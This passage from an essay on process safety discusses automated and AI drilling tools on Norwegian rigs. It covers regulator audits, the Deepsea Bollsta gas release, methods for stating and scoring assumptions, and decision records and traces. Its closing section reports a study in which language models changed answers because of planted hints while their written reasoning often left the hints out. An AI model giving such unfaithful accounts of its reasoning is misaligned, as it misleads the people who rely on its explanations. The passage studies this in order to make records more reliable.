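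Standing records also go out of date. The suppliers updated the systems on Askepott several times, sometimes changing the functions and screens. Crews passed new instructions from shift to shift without revising the written procedures. In another audit of automated drilling, on the rig Transocean Enabler, Havtil suggested that Equinor and its contractor had not adequately updated their analyses when the software changed. A company should review its standing records before the crew starts using each new version.

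### Whether paperwork crowds out judgement

Every standing record adds a document that the crew should know, and the case against adding more is serious. Hayes, in *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations* (2013), argues that high-hazard organisations rely critically on the judgement of senior operations staff, often without realising it, and that an excessive focus on process has obscured this. Hayes quotes an oil refinery executive who thought there was nothing to study about operational decisions because the procedures covered everything.

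One of Hayes's stories is about a nuclear power station with two reactors. While one was shut down for maintenance, staff found a failed weld inside it. A shift manager who came on duty later asked the specialists whether the running reactor could have the same fault, and what the worst credible damage would be. They could not rule out the fault or a significant gas release. No procedure covered the situation, and the manager shut down the running reactor.

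That reactor turned out to have a similar fault, but analysis showed that it could not have leaked gas. The station lost a week of generation, and the site manager congratulated the shift manager on making the right decision.

Paperwork can lead people to make worse decisions. If a form had required a calculated risk, the shift manager would have had no number to enter and might have felt obliged to keep the reactor running. But the two questions and the specialists' answers would make a good record, and they would fit in four lines. They would also help anyone who later judged the decision, because the shutdown looks like an expensive mistake if judged only by its outcome.

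The Askepott audit suggests that Hayes is right to worry about process. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found plenty of documents on the rig. The companies told the auditors that people on board would know the risk assessments and the resulting measures, but supervisors and crew knew little about either. The short guides to Novos were mostly setup checklists and did not explain what the operator had to do once it was running. KCA Deutag had registered a fault in the design of the screens and then closed the case without fixing it. The company relied on the supplier's assurances and on an analysis that it had not seen and could not obtain.

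The companies paid closer attention to performance targets. They timed individual operations to two decimal places and presented the results every morning. Some managers had little sense of how this could put crews under time pressure.

Hayes (2012) suggests turning the "line in the sand" into a procedure, similar to the permits that companies already require for dangerous work. Through this procedure, companies would acknowledge that managers have to make such decisions, help them make better ones, and open the decisions to audit. Hayes reports no results from trying it out.

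The objection is therefore a good reason to keep records short, especially those that managers write on shift. A manager should be able to record the limit and the reason for it in ordinary words, and "we could not rule it out" should count as a reason. The company should remove any box on the form that nobody reads.

### Adopting a tool

A company has months to decide whether to adopt a new system, and later decisions depend on that choice. For example, a driller can respond well to an alarm only if someone made sure, before buying the system, that drillers could understand it.

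In Norway the relevant duty is technology qualification, required by section 9 of the Facilities Regulations. The regulator gave some of the details in an order to Equinor, *Order after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022). The company's criteria must cover the technology's development, testing and use, and the technology must fit with solutions already accepted.

Qualification therefore tests the assumptions behind the decision to adopt. Havtil has issued three orders to two oil companies that used or planned to use automated drilling systems without completing qualification. The orders rest mainly on section 9, and none cites section 11. They concern automation in general, which combines measurements, calculations and machine control and need not involve AI. They are still relevant to AI, because a company that buys an AI tool also has to ask whose tests show that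 the tool will work on its own rigs.

### Equinor and Novos

Equinor at first treated Novos as an upgrade to existing equipment. It did not begin to qualify the system until two months after signing the purchase contract. In effect, Equinor assumed that the system brought no new risks it needed to examine before buying.

Equinor also assumed that a factory test could substitute for experience on a rig. In June 2019 the version of Novos for Johan Sverdrup went through a factory test of its software and hardware. Equinor based its decision to start using the system on this test and on the availability of installation procedures and user manuals. It did not install or try the system on Johan Sverdrup before extending it to several other facilities.

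The other tests mostly covered software, hardware and technical connections. Equinor could not point to any criteria for human or operational factors, and explained only that users had taken part. It therefore had no evidence for the assumption that crews could follow the automation and take over, and this assumption turned out to be wrong in a number of cases on Askepott.

The companies lost track of another assumption. DNV verified the design of Novos partly on the assumption that somebody would assess the risks of operating the system, including work procedures and interaction with safety systems. The auditors found no systematic assessment of the human, operational and organisational risks. A reader of DNV's verification could therefore have been more reassured than was justified.

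In its qualification documents, Equinor planned to evaluate how Novos performed after use on the first three mobile rigs in 2019, before installing it on the rest, but nobody carried out the evaluation. By then, Equinor's contracts with the drilling companies Odfjell and Transocean already required them to install and use Novos. A contract with Valaris followed in 2019 and one with Maersk in 2020. Acting on a poor result would have been expensive, which may help explain why the evaluation never happened.

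The company effectively decided to adopt Novos when it wrote the system into those contracts. A record prepared just before a rig switches the system on comes too late to influence much. Companies should complete the record before signing, or include a clause that lets them withdraw the requirement if the tests go badly.

At the time of the 2022 audit, Equinor had adopted Novos on at least eight facilities. The regulator ordered the company to draw up proper criteria by 1 May 2023 and to take other measures to keep drilling safe until it had qualified the system. Three meetings followed in 2023, and the regulator asked several times how Equinor's criteria represented real conditions.

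In September 2025 Equinor confirmed that it had installed Novos on several facilities and planned to use it on more. It had chosen to keep the system at Technology Readiness Level 4, "ready for first use", on its scale for the maturity of new technology, so the qualification had not advanced since 2022. Havtil (2025) called the extension of its use a serious breach of the regulations. On 19 December it ordered Equinor to complete the demonstration before using Novos on any further facilities, with a deadline of 1 June 2026. Havtil's notice of the order does not record whether Equinor met the deadline.

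The label "ready for first use" describes what a company knows before it has any experience with a system. By 2025 Equinor had years of experience with Novos but had not used that experience to show that the system met the requirements. Neither order cites an accident caused by Novos, and the system may well be safe. But Equinor had not proved that it was, and each new rig meant more people relied on the same untested assumptions.

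### Vår Energi and other companies' experience

Vår Energi, another oil company operating in Norway, took a different shortcut. Havtil audited the company in December 2025, interviewing three managers and reviewing its documents. The company wanted to use Novos and Sekal's drilling automation system, Drilltronics. Havtil reported that Vår Energi considered both systems proven because the industry had used them since 2017. The company relied on the suppliers' assessments and on positive experience elsewhere, and concluded that it did not need to qualify the systems.

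A company has some reason to rely on suppliers' tests and other companies' experience, since it cannot repeat every test a supplier has done, and years of use on other rigs are real evidence. But Vår Energi made no assessments of its own when it installed and used the two systems. It therefore assumed that the suppliers had tested what mattered on its rigs, and that other companies' experience would apply to its own crews and equipment.

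Other companies' experience with Novos was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Equinor, a major user, had skipped the evaluation that would have let others rely on its early use. The regulator had published serious criticism of the system's use on Askepott in 2022. Software updates had also changed Novos, so "in use since 2017" did not refer to one unchanging product. A company that adopts a system later can easily mistake widespread use for evidence of testing, when each user has assumed that somebody else did the tests.

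Vår Energi did recognise that three other technologies, LogiX Orchestra, Wired Pipe and AutoROP, needed qualification. It had no qualification process, so it used its general procedure for managing changes. Havtil found this procedure unsuited to setting criteria for a single technology or for several working together. The company referred to a DNV standard for qualification but could not show the criteria that the standard requires. It also could not explain how it would qualify the combination, beyond checking the installation and running an acceptance test. It therefore had no good grounds for assuming that systems that worked separately would work safely together.

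The risk assessments for the new technology did not clearly address major accidents, although Havtil had discussed the problems of automated drilling with Vår Energi in a separate meeting in 2024. On 5 February 2026, Havtil (2026) ordered the company to prepare criteria that represent the actual conditions of use, and to show through qualification that the technologies can meet the requirements, before it uses the systems. Havtil also demanded a binding plan for this work within two weeks.

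A good adoption record would have exposed both companies' assumptions while they could still act on them. For each assumption, the record should show whether the evidence comes from the company's own tests, the supplier or use elsewhere. If it comes from use elsewhere, the record should also include the software version and the reasons the conditions are similar enough.

The company should then treat each further rig as a new decision. Aker BP tried the computer-vision system CleanSight on one rig, the Noble Integrator, before extending its use, and the supplier, DrillDocs (2026), calls the trial a successful validation. That is a better basis than a factory test, but Aker BP still has to assume that the cameras will show the material coming up from the well as clearly on the next rig, and that the crew there will respond in the same way. A short record for each rig could list which of these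 assumptions someone has checked there and which the company has carried over from the first rig.

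## Stating the assumptions

An entry such as "the crew will respond in the same way" is hard to check unless it also states what the crew must do and how quickly. A company needs four steps to state its assumptions properly. It finds them, including those nobody has mentioned, and rewrites each as a statement that someone could show to be false. It then picks out those that the decision depends on and that could plausibly fail, and judges how good the knowledge behind them is. A gas release in 2025 shows how much can go wrong even when people have written an assumption down.

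### The gas release on Deepsea Bollsta

On 23 September 2025, the crew of the rig Deepsea Bollsta was permanently plugging an old well for Equinor on the Troll field. The planners had made a wrong assumption about what lay behind a steel pipe. The measuring tool was a conventional acoustic instrument, not an AI system.

The crew had to cut the casing, the steel pipe that lines the well, about 160 metres below the seabed. If gas had collected behind the casing, the cut would release it. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, can seal a well, but cutting with it closed takes special equipment. The planners intended to leave it open, provided there was no gas.

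To find out, engineers lowered a logging tool that sends sound waves through the casing. The tool uses the echoes to calculate acoustic impedance, which is a material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. Impedance is low for gas, higher for liquid and usually highest for cement. Engineers first have to calibrate the tool at a depth where they know what is behind the casing. According to Havtil, the procedure required a stretch with liquid, and the planners assumed there was liquid between 500 and 600 metres, but that stretch contained gas.

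The acoustic impedance readings therefore came out below the expected 1.6 MRayl. Twice they fell outside the quality limits in the procedure, and nobody followed this up. According to Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026), the supplier's procedure required an engineer who got such readings to switch off a constant that the tool's formula uses to correct for the curve of the casing. This increased the error, shifting the values by about 1.4 MRayl and making gas look like liquid. The specialists on land who interpreted the log did not know that anyone could switch the constant off, and they reported liquid.

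Just before four in the morning the crew cut the casing with the preventer open. Water and gas reached the drill floor before anyone could close the valve. About 930 kilograms of gas escaped with 114 people on board, according to Havtil's *Equinor Deepsea Bollsta investigation of well control incident*. One person had minor injuries, and the gas did not ignite. Specialists later reprocessed the log and found gas from 648 metres up to the wellhead.

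The regulator, Havtil, and the company, Equinor, disagree about how serious the incident was. Havtil concluded that it could have become a major accident and that the crew made the cut without any barriers. Equinor maintains that barriers against the reservoir itself were in place and that the gas was a trapped pocket. Its analysts put the chance of ignition at about 1.3% in the room where the crew sieves the returning drilling fluid, and at about 0.7% on the drill floor. Both investigations found that the calibration was wrong.

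The engineers calibrated the tool by assuming that liquid was present, then used the tool to check for it. Because this check relied on the assumption, it could not show that the assumption was false.

This assumption was also written down, with a number that the readings contradicted, but nobody had connected it to the decision about the preventer. The documents given to the logging engineer did not mention looking for gas, so the engineer had little reason to treat an odd calibration reading as a warning about the cut. If the plan had stated that the crew could leave the preventer open only if there was liquid at the calibration depth, the same reading would have been a clear reason to stop.

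The planners also relied on the field's history. People Havtil interviewed believed that nobody had ever seen gas behind this size of casing on Troll, and the planners ordered no equipment for cutting with the preventer closed. When Equinor searched its records after the incident, it found another Troll well, P-24, with a significant volume of trapped gas behind the same size of casing. Logs there had also shown sufficient barriers. If the plan had stated that no Troll well had had gas behind this size of casing, a colleague could have checked the claim.

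### Finding tacit assumptions

*Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* (Flage and Askeland, 2020) distinguishes explicit assumptions from tacit ones. To calculate a risk, analysts make explicit assumptions about, for example, how many people are exposed or how reliable a safety system is. A tacit assumption is part of a judgement. When an engineer puts the chance of a leak at 1%, the estimate depends on the engineer's belief about how the system works as much as on any stated figure, even if the engineer has never put that belief into words.

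A careful reader can find the explicit assumptions in the documents. Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues did this with a published study of flood risk in the Norwegian city of Bergen (*Managing assumptions in climate risk assessments using assumption-based planning*, 2025). They marked every passage that related to an assumption, rewrote each as a plain statement, merged duplicates and removed irrelevant ones, which left 23 assumptions. This method works well on a document that sets out its reasoning, but it will miss most of what the original researchers took for granted.

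Less guidance is available on tacit assumptions. According to *Contributions to risk management*, researchers have several methods for grading the knowledge behind a risk assessment but lack methods for identifying which knowledge is relevant. *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions* (Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen, 2020) proposes one.

On a rig, the quickest way to find the assumptions behind a decision is probably to work backwards. The person in charge imagines that the decision has turned out badly and asks what must have been false. Someone from outside the planning team should join, because people who have planned a job together tend to take the same things for granted.

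Asking about an assumption is not always enough. In the last review before the cut on Deepsea Bollsta, someone asked about cutting with the preventer open. The others answered that the log had shown no gas, and the discussion ended there. The answer should have come from evidence that did not depend on the same calibration as the log.

### What an AI system adds

People who rely on an AI system's output nearly always make the five assumptions below, often without noticing. A company can use them as a checklist, since they are based on problems that Havtil and DNV describe in the petroleum industry.

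| Assumption | How it can fail | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| The training data resemble present conditions | The provider trained the model on wells with different geology | Rock types, depths and equipment in the training data with those on site |
| The sensors are sound | A gauge drifts and feeds the model false readings | The sensor with a separate instrument |
| The model version is the tested one | The provider updates the software | The version number on the screen with the one in the test report |
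| The case lies within the tested range | The well goes deeper than any test | Present conditions with the limits of the tests |
| People can step in if the system fails | The hazard develops faster than they can respond | The time available with the time a response takes |

The first assumption is often the hardest to check, because the provider may not disclose its training data or may not even have documented it. A company without this information can still rely on its own tests, as long as it records their limits.

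Norwegian risk analysts already call such limits a "validity envelope". The term is used in NORSOK Z-013, the industry's standard for risk assessment, which the Management Regulations refer to as a way of meeting their requirements. *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) describes the envelope as a list of conditions under which analysts may use a simplified method. For one method of estimating explosion loads, the conditions include natural ventilation, natural gas as the only fuel and a maximum size for the area. A company could write a similar envelope for an AI tool, specifying depths, rock types and sensor models. It would cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, so a well could satisfy all of them and still be unusual in some other way.

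The company should also state exactly which parts of the system it has tested. Equinor had qualified the logging tool used on Deepsea Bollsta, but had concentrated on the sensor, which measured correctly. The qualification did not cover the manuals or the software that turned measurements into results, which is where the error arose. In an AI system, the model turns measurements into results, so stating only that the tool is qualified may hide the most important gap.

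The fifth assumption needs both the time the hazard takes to develop and the time the response takes. The crew on Deepsea Bollsta recognised the problem and followed the procedure. But Equinor allows the type of valve they used up to 60 seconds to close, and the gas reached the rig sooner than that.

### An invented drilling decision

In an invented case, a drilling supervisor has to choose the density of the drilling fluid for the next section of a well. This heavy liquid fills the well and holds back the oil, gas and water in the rock. Engineers express the pore pressure in the rock, also called the formation pressure, as an equivalent fluid density. A column of liquid 1.50 times as dense as water would just balance a formation pressure of 1.50. If the drilling fluid is lighter than that, fluids from the rock can flow into the well, and if it is much heavier, it may crack the rock.

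An AI tool estimates the formation pressure at 1.50 and recommends a fluid density of 1.55. Before seeing this, the supervisor had judged 1.60 necessary. The supervisor settles on 1.56.

The supervisor wants to keep the fluid at least 0.03 above the formation pressure, because pulling the drill pipe up briefly lowers the pressure in the well. With the fluid at 1.56, the formation pressure can therefore be as high as 1.53, so the tool's estimate can be too low by at most 0.03. The table shows the four assumptions the supervisor writes down, each beside the wording people more often use.

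| Vague version | Checkable version | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is reliable | The formation pressure stays within 0.03 of the estimate of 1.50 throughout the section | Measure it directly with a downhole tester that has its own gauge |
| The sensors are working | With the pumps off, the downhole sensor agrees to within 0.01 with the density of the fluid weighed at the surface | Compare the two whenever the crew stops to add pipe |
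| The tool suits this well | The section ends above 3,200 metres, the greatest depth at which the company has tested the tool | Read the depth on the driller's screen |
| The crew can step in | The crew can raise the fluid in the well to 1.60 within four hours | Count the weighting material on board and time the mixing |

People could defend the vague versions after almost any outcome. If the formation pressure turned out to be 1.54, someone could still call the estimate fairly reliable, but nobody could claim it was accurate to within 0.03.

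The supervisor derived the 0.03 from the decision, not from the tool's brochure. If the provider promises accuracy only to within 0.05, the supervisor can see before drilling starts that the evidence does not support a density of 1.56. The density of 1.55 that the tool advised would require an estimate accurate to within 0.02.

Even specialists find it hard to write assumptions this way. Eisinger and colleagues list the assumption that flood models are "sufficiently accurate", which nobody can show to be false until someone decides how accurate is sufficient. They also list the assumption that rainfall above 60 millimetres an hour, with 20 running through the sewers and 40 over the surface, represents a storm that comes once in a hundred years. This is at least two assumptions, because such storms could become more frequent as the climate changes, and badly maintained sewers could carry less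 than 20 millimetres. Different people would notice each failure, so each assumption needs its own line.

Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for British government analysts, contains some useful fields for a list of assumptions. Analysts describe each assumption in plain English and give its basis, a numerical value where possible, a range around that value and the next review date. They also note which other assumptions it depends on.

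In the invented case, the estimate depends on the sensor, so the supervisor specifies a tester with its own gauge. The crew can't run that test until the well reaches rock that fluids flow through easily enough, so they will start the section on an unconfirmed estimate. The supervisor should record this too.

### Which assumptions the decision depends on

The supervisor takes too many things for granted to list them all. James Dewar's 2002 book on assumption-based planning, which Eisinger and colleagues follow, gives two tests for shortening the list. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require a significant change of plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail while the plan is still in use. Planners concentrate on the assumptions that meet both tests and give each one a signpost, an event or threshold that shows it is failing.

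In the invented case, the supervisor also assumes that the tool is running the version the company tested. This assumption is load-bearing because the tests are not evidence about a different version. But software updates on the rig are blocked until the crew finishes the section, so the assumption is not vulnerable, and the supervisor leaves it off the list. The supervisor also expects the lighter fluid to save half a day. Many things could prevent that, so this assumption is vulnerable, but it is not load-bearing because the supervisor would choose 1.56 anyway.

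These two tests give only yes or no answers. Assumption deviation risk is a finer measure, covering both the risk that an assumption proves wrong and what would follow if it did. The risk researcher Terje Aven introduced the idea in 2013, according to *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment* by Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues. In Aven's approach, an analyst considers deviations of different sizes, how probable each is and how each would affect the consequences. The analyst then judges how strong the knowledge behind these assessments is.

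For the invented estimate, a small deviation would put the formation pressure at 1.52. The fluid would still be 0.04 above it, and nothing would need to change. At 1.54 the difference would be 0.02, less than the supervisor wants, so the crew would have to make the fluid heavier. At 1.57 the formation pressure would exceed that of the fluid, and fluids from the rock could enter the well. An ordinary sensitivity analysis would cover these three outcomes. Aven's approach also considers how likely each one is and how much is known about that likelihood.

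Eisinger and colleagues argue that a typical assessment has too many assumptions to give each one a probability and include them all in the risk calculation. They add that estimating the probabilities tends to require new assumptions.

Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, built a more manageable scheme on the same idea. For each assumption, the analyst judges how likely a deviation is, how sensitive the calculated risk is to it, and how strong the knowledge is. These judgements place the assumption in one of six classes, each with its own strategy for treating it. Berner and Flage tried the method on a risk assessment of a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry, adjusted it, and concluded that the adjusted version gave systematic guidance. One lifting operation is a narrow test, but the three judgements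 have since entered ordinary practice. Since 2024, NORSOK Z-013 has required analysts to assess how critical the assumptions are, and Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues report that the standard's proposed method uses much the same three judgements.

Bani-Mustafa and colleagues quantify more of this in their version, which they developed for the risk of flooding at a nuclear power plant. They calculate the expected deviation as the difference between the value experts believe is correct and the assumed value, divided by the assumed value. They then compare this with the margin, which is how far the assumption can deviate before the decision would change.

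Suppose measurements from a nearby well in the invented case suggest a formation pressure of 1.52. The expected deviation is (1.52 − 1.50) / 1.50, or about 1.3%, and the margin is (1.53 − 1.50) / 1.50, or 2%. The decision stands, but the expected deviation would use up two thirds of the margin.

The method gives the same score to every deviation that experts consider more than 30% likely, so an assumption that will probably hold can rank with one that is almost certainly wrong. It also covers only assumptions that change a number in the risk model, which excludes many assumptions about how people will behave.

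Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also warn that cautious assumptions can mislead. A company comparing a risk with a fixed limit can concentrate on deviations from its assumptions that increase the danger. But when it compares two options, deviations in either direction matter, because exaggerating the risk of one option can make a worse one look better. In the invented case, 1.60 is safer than 1.56 only against fluids entering the well, since a heavier fluid is more likely to crack the rock. The supervisor should examine the assumptions behind 1.60 as closely as those behind 1.56.

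### Scoring the knowledge

Eisinger and colleagues used a simpler method for Bergen, partly because they had no access to the original models and could not test how sensitive the results were. They scored the knowledge behind each of the 23 assumptions as low, medium or high on four criteria: how well people understand the phenomenon and how good the models are; how much data there is and how reliable it is; whether experts agree; and how realistic the assumption is.

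The team then converted the four scores into a level of risk, with strong knowledge meaning low risk. It rated ten assumptions as low risk, seven as medium and six as high. It proposed no measures for the low-risk assumptions, at least a signpost for the medium-risk ones, and at least a signpost and a further measure for the high-risk ones.

The assumption that 60% of the world's population will live in urban areas by 2030 was rated low risk because the trend is clearly visible. Using data from 2015 to 2018 to analyse future flooding was rated medium risk, and the assumption about the hundred-year storm was rated high risk.

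An assumption is low risk if it has at least two high scores and no low ones, medium risk if it has at most one low score, and high risk if it has at least one low score and no high ones.

Scoring four criteria at three levels gives 81 combinations, and 22 of them fit none of the rule's three parts. These 22 have two or more low scores and at least one high score. An assumption with one low and three medium scores fits both the medium and high parts. Read literally, the rule also makes every low-risk assumption medium-risk, but applying the parts in order avoids this. The table shows the rule's result for every combination, with a suggested repair.

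| Scores on the four criteria | Risk under the Bergen rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| No low, two or more high | Low, and literally also medium | Low |
| No low, at most one high | Medium | Medium |
| One low, at least one high | Medium | Medium |
| One low, three medium | Medium and high | High |
| Two or more low, no high | High | High |
| Two or more low, at least one high | None | High |

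The repair assigns the higher level in each doubtful case, consistent with Havtil's insistence on precaution where knowledge is weak. Eisinger and colleagues published only the resulting levels, not the separate scores, so it is unclear whether any of their 23 assumptions fell into the gap. They also stress that they are not hydrologists and that their results illustrate a method. They found that the scoring worked rather well, though the criteria overlap and people interpret the terms differently.

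An assumption can easily fall into this gap. In the invented case, the supervisor scores the assumption that the estimate is within 0.03. The first score is high because engineers understand formation pressure well. The score for data is low because only one nearby well has measured pressures. Agreement is also low, because the supervisor had wanted a much heavier fluid than the tool advised. Realism is medium. The whole decision depends on this assumption, yet the Bergen rule gives it no risk level, while the repaired rule classes it as high-risk.

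The Bergen method has a more serious weakness for high-hazard work, because it bases an assumption's risk level only on knowledge and ignores what would happen if the assumption failed. Before the cut on Deepsea Bollsta, the planners could plausibly have scored their knowledge of the well as strong, because they had a cement log, a map of the rock layers that showed no source of gas above the reservoir, and general agreement. Their assumption could then have been rated low-risk and received no follow-up, even though its failure could kill people.

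A company should therefore apply Dewar's two tests first and follow up every assumption that passes both. It can then use the score to decide how much effort to give each one. It should also count pieces of evidence as separate only if they don't rely on the same source. Havtil's *Learning following a well control incident on Deepsea Bollsta* advises companies to assess barriers by how they actually function in the situation, and not by assumed function or interpreted data alone. On Deepsea Bollsta, people agreed that there was no gas largely because they had all relied on the same log.

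Planners can score the recurring assumptions about an AI tool in advance and put them in a standing record, so that a supervisor on shift doesn't have to score them. The supervisor then only needs to write down the few assumptions that belong to the day's decision, with their numbers, and mark any that nobody has been able to check yet.

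## Recording what the AI system contributed

In the invented drilling case, the supervisor lists four assumptions that must stay true for a fluid density of 1.56 to be safe. The list leaves out that the supervisor had planned on 1.60 until the AI tool recommended 1.55. If fluid from the rock later enters the well, an investigator will want to know whether the supervisor would have used a heavier fluid without the tool, but will not be able to tell from a list of assumptions.

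A decision record needs fields for the AI system's input and output, and for what the person thought before and after seeing the output.

### The fields and the questions they answer

The table fills in each field for the invented case. The times, depths, ranges and version number are invented too.

| Field | Later question it answers | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the AI | Did the tool address the supervisor's actual problem? | Lowest fluid density that stays 0.03 above the formation pressure from 2,600 to 3,100 metres |
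| Inputs | Did the tool have correct and current data? | Downhole sensor and gas readings up to 09:40; measured pressures from one nearby well |
| Model and version | Had the company tested this version? | Pressure tool, version 4.2, the version in the company's test report |
| Output and stated uncertainty | What did the tool advise, and how precise was its estimate? | Formation pressure 1.50, with a 90% range of 1.48 to 1.52; recommended density 1.55 |
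| What the person saw | Did the screen show the uncertainty? | 1.55 in green on the main screen; the range on a second page, which the supervisor opened |
| Own judgement beforehand | What did the person intend before seeing the advice? | 1.60, written down at 09:20 |
| Alternatives | What else could the person have chosen? | 1.55 or 1.60; measuring the pressure first was not yet possible |
| Final decision | Who decided what, and when? | 1.56, drilling supervisor, 10:30 |
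| Reasons for following or overriding the advice | Why did the person move towards the advice, or away from it? | Below 1.60 because the tool had today's readings and heavier fluid may crack the rock; above 1.55 because only one nearby well has measured pressures |
| Link to the system log | Where is the evidence for the entries about the AI? | Run 317 at 09:42; copy saved in the well file |

The record should include the question the AI system was asked, because a correct answer to the wrong question can look like good advice. The supervisor asked for the lowest safe density, so the tool did not calculate the highest density the rock could take. A reviewer who saw only "recommended density: 1.55" might assume that the calculation covered both limits. If the AI system is a language model, the record should include the whole prompt, with earlier messages in the conversation and any standing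 instructions from the company, because all of these can affect the answer.

The record can refer to a saved file of the AI system's inputs, because there may be thousands of sensor readings, too many to copy into a form. The file must preserve the readings as they were when the system used them. The person filling in the form should add a note of any inputs they knew were missing or out of date.

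The record has separate fields for the system's output and what the screen showed because the two can differ. A log may contain a range that the main screen leaves out, and on the Askepott rig two systems displayed the same information differently. A screenshot is the easiest way to fill in the screen field. If the supervisor in the invented case had never opened the second page, a reviewer reading the record would have reason to examine the screen's design as well as the supervisor's judgement.

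The range also explains the tool's recommendation of 1.55, which is the top of the range, 1.52, plus the 0.03 that the supervisor asked for. But the range covers only the uncertainty that the tool can calculate from its data. The true uncertainty may be larger if this well differs from the wells in the training data, and the supervisor added 0.01 partly to allow for that.

The person's own judgement is the hardest field to recover later. After seeing the tool's 1.55, the supervisor may start to find 1.60 excessive, and might honestly remember having judged 1.58. The entry needs its own timestamp so that a reviewer can check in the log that the tool ran afterwards.

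Many forms would offer only "accepted" or "rejected", and neither describes the supervisor's choice of 1.56. The supervisor mostly followed the advice but departed from it slightly, and had a reason for each. People should also give a reason when they accept advice unchanged. "It matched my own figure" and "I had no time to check it" would look the same in a log that records only "accepted", but a reviewer would judge the two decisions very differently.

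Ten fields are too many for someone to fill in while running a shift. Software can record the inputs, version, output and log link, and save a screenshot. A manager with a few minutes can write down their own judgement, the decision, the reason and the run number, then fill in the rest later from the log.

### Decision traces

People cannot keep records for a system that makes ten decisions a second. Several recent proposals have software write a decision trace instead, which is a record of each decision and the grounds for it. An ordinary system log might show only that a robot stopped, while a trace would also show which sensor reading led to the stop and which other actions the software had compared.

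*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes one such design, TRACE. The robot's software first identifies objects and links each one to the sensor readings behind it. It then estimates things it cannot observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked, and saves the steps from the readings to the estimate. Next it compares possible actions and saves its choice, the reason for it, the alternatives, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently. Finally, it compares the robot's actual movement with the intended one.

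In Temel's example, a warehouse robot stops when a worker is 1.5 metres away. The trace records the distance and a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. It also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. A drilling tool could likewise list the pressure at which its recommendation would change, and a supervisor could use that figure as a signpost.

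The reason in this trace is informative because it comes from the rules the software uses to select an action. A neural network may still have recognised the worker, and the trace does not show how.

Temel tested the design only in a computer simulation of a warehouse, over 500 decision cycles in five situations. The simulation included faults such as missing camera images and broken links between evidence and decision. A decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and the rationale. No independent engineer tried to reconstruct any decisions from the logs. Temel also estimated the scores of rival methods from their design without running them.

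Temel reports that 98.1% of decisions were reconstructable, but also that 23 of the 500 records failed, which would make the rate 95.4%. Neither figure is much evidence about real robots, because the test mostly reproduced the failure rates programmed into it. Temel set the simulation to cut off the rationale in 2% of cycles and to run out of time for the alternative conditions in 2.5%, which comes to about 23 failures in 500.

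A robot making ten decisions a second produces about 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of traces a day. To limit storage, Temel suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions, with summaries of the rest. In high-hazard work, however, an assumption may fail weeks after a decision that nobody had reason to flag, and by then the full trace would be gone. A company using this scheme could automatically flag every decision that someone writes up in a decision record, so that the system keeps its full trace.

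### Journals for language models and agents

Two other proposals deal with language models. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system built around small models that run on a company's own equipment. The system decides whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether it has enough evidence to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, including a decision to let a request through, it writes a trace that records the type of decision, the policy behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome.

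Zhou and colleagues ran experiments on how well the safeguards work together. When they withheld the earlier evidence from the final check, the check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. They did not test whether a reviewer could use the traces to work out what had gone wrong.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes journals for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An activity journal lists the agent's actions and the tools it used. A decision journal adds the context, sources, policy conditions, the agent's reasoning, and any human approval or correction.

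Cheng and colleagues illustrate the framework with an agent that drafts emails. In the sample log, the agent writes a draft and waits for a person, who tells it to change the date of an event to October 31. The agent then starts a new draft. A reviewer can see what the person changed, but not why. The agent may have got the original date wrong, or the event may have moved. Cheng and colleagues did not evaluate the framework.

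None of these three works showed that a trace helps an investigator. Showing that would require people who were not involved to work from the traces alone. The designs are still useful as lists of what software can save. A trace can capture thousands of decisions as they happen, without relying on anyone's memory. It cannot contain the 1.60 that the supervisor had in mind at 09:20 unless the supervisor enters it, so it does not replace the decision record. Where AI controls a process directly, most of the explanation has to come from the trace and the standing record.

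### Whether an AI explanation is evidence

Cheng and colleagues include the agent's reasoning in their decision journals. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor can also ask an AI assistant to explain a recommendation and paste the reply into the record. Both kinds of text can read like a colleague's account of how they reached a conclusion.

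Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be right about the subject. For example, an assistant might attribute a low pressure estimate to the type of rock, which might well have that effect, when it had repeated a figure from yesterday's report.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested for this by giving twelve language models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, mostly on academic subjects. The models answered first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

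Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate varied with the kind of hint and with the model, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not reliably better.

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
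| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The first two hints are the most relevant to a rig, where a prompt may well contain the previous shift's figure or a senior engineer's opinion. In Young's experiment, when a professor's opinion had changed the answer, the reasoning omitted that opinion almost half the time. The supervisor in the invented case should therefore record 1.60 but keep it out of the prompt. Otherwise a language model might give an answer closer to 1.60 because of the prompt, and the supervisor would mistake that answer for independent support.

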